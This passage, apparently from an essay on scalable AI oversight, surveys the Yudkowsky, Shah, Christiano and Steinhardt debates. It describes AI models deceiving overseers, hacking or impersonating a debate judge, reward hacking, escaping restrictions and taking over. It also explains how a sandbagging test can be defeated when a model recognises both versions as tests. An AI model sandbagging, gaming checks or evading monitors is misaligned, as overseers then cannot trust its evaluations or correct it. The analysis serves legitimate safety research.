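This is a worst case, because some misaligned models would fail or get caught, which would give developers a chance to correct them.

### Yudkowsky's case against learning from weaker models

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic than Irving. When the two debated at a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he expected that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). So although Irving doubts current methods, he does not think the problem is out of reach.

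In an earlier criticism of amplification, Yudkowsky argued that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years. By the same reasoning, the first AI system able to align its successors would already have to be very intelligent, and therefore dangerous. A long series of small, successful steps, starting from a model too weak to be dangerous, would count against this argument. The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 was one such step, but it cannot show that a long series would succeed.

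Yudkowsky also predicted how attempts to train models to accept human correction will fail. If researchers stop a model from plotting against them in a simple setting, he expects it to start again in a more complicated one where they can still see its plots. He expects them to keep trying new methods until one seems to work there too, but that method will fail when they rely on it in a setting where they can't see the plots.

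Even useless methods can pass a test if researchers try enough of them. If 20 useless methods each had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The first part of the prediction can be tested now. If methods developed in simple settings usually worked on the first try in harder ones, Yudkowsky would appear to be wrong about it. Some of Chen and colleagues' methods did work on models up to 4.7 times larger, but these were the best of many. The last part is much harder to test because it concerns settings in which people cannot tell whether a method has failed.

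### The exchange with Shah

In late 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed many of these questions in writing. Shah suggested that training with debate might turn out well even without other safeguards, because the models might become better than people at alignment research before they developed a drive to win debates by any means.

A commenter raised an objection they thought was close to Yudkowsky's. They argued that a debater really trying to win would think of escaping its restrictions and hacking the judge, while one not trying so hard would be too weak to do anything important. Shah replied that people are very capable without trying to win in such an extreme sense. The commenter conceded that there were other possibilities, such as a debater that tried to win within the spirit of the rules.

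Shah thought the chance of disaster in the story might be 30% or 50%, but called the estimate very unstable and did not present the plan as safe. Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether disaster was close to certain, as Yudkowsky believed.

Giving highly capable debaters a real opportunity to tamper with the judging process would help to settle the disagreement between Shah and Yudkowsky. Shah's story would become less plausible if the debaters tampered, and Yudkowsky's view would become less plausible if they reliably kept to arguing. Kenton and colleagues saw a mild form of tampering when a model being trained without a critic wrote comments that appeared to come from its judge. However, that model exploited a weakness only through what it wrote in its answers, which is very different from breaking out of its computer.

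### Christiano's even odds

Christiano, who proposed amplification and helped to develop debate, was also pessimistic by November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution during a period of very rapid AI progress. This resembles Leike's plan, but with much less time to check their work.

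A combination of approaches might be more likely to work than any single one, unless they all fail under the same conditions, such as when models have learned to hide their aims.

In a lecture published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano described current fixes as "promising but partial". Training produces models that pursue high scores, and when developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Evidence that penalties stop cheating would weaken Christiano's case if it came from a detection method not used in training and the effect lasted for several generations of models.

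Christiano has nevertheless disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much people can learn in advance. In 2022 Christiano argued that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in controlled experiments and measure whether their fixes worked. If models started behaving well only to avoid correction, he thought there was a better than 50% chance that researchers could study that in the same way. The experiments on judge hacking support his claim about reward hacking, but they don't show that the fixes would still work on a superintelligence.

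### A model trained to oversee another

Most research on AI-assisted oversight uses general-purpose models as assistants. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a plan for the research organisation Transluce, instead proposes training an assistant specifically to understand another model. The assistant would first learn from a large collection of experiments on that model, then practise oversight tasks with verifiable answers, and finally learn to turn plain-language questions into tests a computer can run.

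One question might be when a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. In Steinhardt's example, a program generates 20 tasks of a certain kind and gives each to the model twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety evaluation. Another model rates the answers from 0 to 10. If the average score is more than 1.5 points higher without the label, the program counts this as sandbagging. The assistant's job is to suggest kinds of task that are likely to produce such a gap, so it has to learn the distribution

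$$P(\text{kind of task} \mid \text{gap} > 1.5)$$

Suppose the model sandbags on one kind of task in 100. Each test needs 40 answers, so a random search would need about 4,000 answers on average to find the first case. A well-trained assistant might suggest the right kind of task almost immediately, and a person could confirm it by running the program once.

Steinhardt's approach has a major advantage over training on human judgements. The correct answer to "what will this program output?" comes from running the program, so it doesn't depend on a weak judge. Steinhardt says this training data cannot be wrong, and conjectures that any well-defined oversight question can be put in this form.

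But a program can report its result correctly and still fail to measure what people care about. If the overseen model recognised both versions of a task as tests, it could deliberately underperform on both, leaving no gap between its scores. The model that rates the answers might also be unable to tell an excellent answer from a good one. Some of the difficulty of judging a stronger model therefore becomes the difficulty of writing a good test, and a person still has to decide whether the test is good.

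Steinhardt plans to build the assistant in stages, like the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to check at each stage whether the project is on track. The approach would be in trouble if more training did not improve the assistant's predictions about new experiments, or if it predicted those experiments well but missed bad behaviours that researchers had secretly trained into a model. Researchers could also test the same assistant on increasingly capable models to see whether it stops working beyond some level of capability.

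### Why the forecasts are weak evidence

Nobody has yet overseen a superintelligence, so none of these researchers has a record of successful forecasts about it. Christiano said in the same lecture that there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past events from which to calculate the risk of an AI takeover. Any number for that risk is a subjective opinion, and so is any number for the chance that oversight will fail beyond human level.

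The numbers are also hard to compare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an earlier interview, Christiano gave a 10% chance of one specific failure, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want but the AI doesn't even try to do it. In the 2026 lecture, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. The estimates could differ because Christiano changed his mind, because the second covers more risks, or because it is conditional on reckless development.

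A researcher who judges one part of the problem well may misjudge another. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that their most obvious forecasting error was expecting slower progress. Faster progress leaves less time to improve oversight, but it does not show whether a particular method will work.

The researchers' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of them have worked together and learned from the same experiments. They also have professional stakes in the answer. The philosopher Carlsmith works at Anthropic, as he acknowledges in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), though his essay on automating alignment research came earlier. Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Irving's organisation has a $160 million grant to look for new approaches.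 These ties do not make anyone's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give the arguments more weight than the people making them.

Some of the disagreements have also persisted despite years of new evidence. Irving recalls sketching one on a blackboard in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable, while Irving expected conditions to change once models passed human level. Both views are compatible with models behaving fairly well below that level, so most of the evidence gathered since could not have settled the argument.
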